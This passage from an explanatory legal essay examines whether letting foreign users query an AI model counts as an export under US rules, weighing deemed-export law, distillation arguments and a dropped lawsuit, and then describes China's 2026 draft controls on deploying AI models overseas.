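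The June 26 letter was a more workable selective control because it named organizations. Anthropic could check an account against a list of about 100 names, and the approved organizations could let their foreign employees use the model, so nobody had to verify each person's nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that on the same day another developer released new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with officials. Such lists are practical for a powerful tool with a few hundred customers, but not for a service that lets customers such as a six-doctor practice sign up in an afternoon.

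### Whether an answer is an export

The order relied on the assumption that giving someone access to a model can be an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might claim to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But API users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the flaw. It wouldn't have affected the doctor in Boston or the one in Lyon.

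Commerce can cover ordinary users only if using the model counts as an export. Under American rules, exports include shipments and transmissions abroad as well as "deemed exports," in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Boston showed the French doctor controlled designs for a chip factory, the engineer would have exported them to France.

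"Release" is separately defined as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing that information on in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a prompt and reply reveal neither technology nor source code. A doctor who sends notes and gets back a letter never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

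BIS's older opinions on remote access also favor Anthropic. Mayer Brown counts three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and says companies across the industry have relied on them. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote use.

Commerce's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, selling them starts to resemble handing over the technology. Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers would support this argument, because the company described distillation as a way of extracting Claude's capabilities.

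The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but expressly excludes object code. With great effort, an expert can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make object code count as a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers count as one.

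This comparison helps more with the doctor in Boston than with the one in Lyon, because the exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States. A company that sends a controlled program to France has exported it, whether as source code or object code. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that it doesn't send them the program.

The risk of distillation also justifies less than the order demanded. A developer needs very many answers to train a competing model, so the risk would support limits on bulk use or on suspicious groups of accounts, but not a license requirement for a single question from a doctor.

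The theory about dangerous answers avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. American export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein says this arguably covers a model's instructions for a cyberattack, if the attack software is itself controlled. I find this the most convincing of the three theories for the few answers it would cover. But a discharge letter is not such an answer, and Lutnick's letter named the models without mentioning particular outputs. To justify banning all use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate those answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that.

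The legal provisions in the letter raise further doubts. One lets BIS require licenses when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person in the world. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency steps that the statute requires.

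The Harvard essay also suggests that the rules might not cover Fable 5 because it is software that is already widely available. That argument is hard to reconcile with the one about release. If users never receive the model, Anthropic has arguably not published it to them.

No court has answered any of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether access is an export.

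Commerce therefore dropped the restriction but still claimed the power to impose it. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict a model's spread. He was describing what could happen to developers that ignore a June 2 executive order, which lets them voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. BIS's November rule on rented computing power left the question open, because it regulates the chips.

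### China's draft rules on model exports

China has proposed restricting where its AI models are deployed rather than where their users are. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to a list of controlled exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, websites, apps and online software.

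*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that a model is restricted if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or it is among the world's ten most capable models. The last test could change a model's status without any change to the model itself, because a competitor's release can push it out of the top ten. Other controls cover selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of a company to foreigners. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

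Models whose weights are already public are exempt. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with more than two trillion parameters, is above the limit, but a company in Frankfurt can download and run the published version. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit, and it is not exempt because its weights are not public.

The draft was open for comment until November 15, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 an account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. People abroad could already use DeepSeek's models, and the registration concerned the transfer of the technology.

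China's draft would be easier to apply than the June order because it doesn't require a provider to know anything about its users. Officials would need to find out whether a Chinese company had installed a restricted model in a foreign data center or licensed it to a foreign firm. Those transactions involve contracts, large files and few parties. But the draft wouldn't control who uses the models, and Beijing may want that control. AsiaOne cites a July report by Reuters that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

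Unlike the American order, the Chinese rule would apply or not depending on where the servers are. Baidu could answer a doctor in Lyon from a data center in Beijing without an export license, but it would need one to host ERNIE 5.0 in Frankfurt. Under the draft, Chinese companies that run their own data centers abroad would get simplified licensing. Without a license, Baidu's router would have to send all requests for the model to servers in China, so any patient notes the doctor submitted would go to a country that has no EU adequacy decision.
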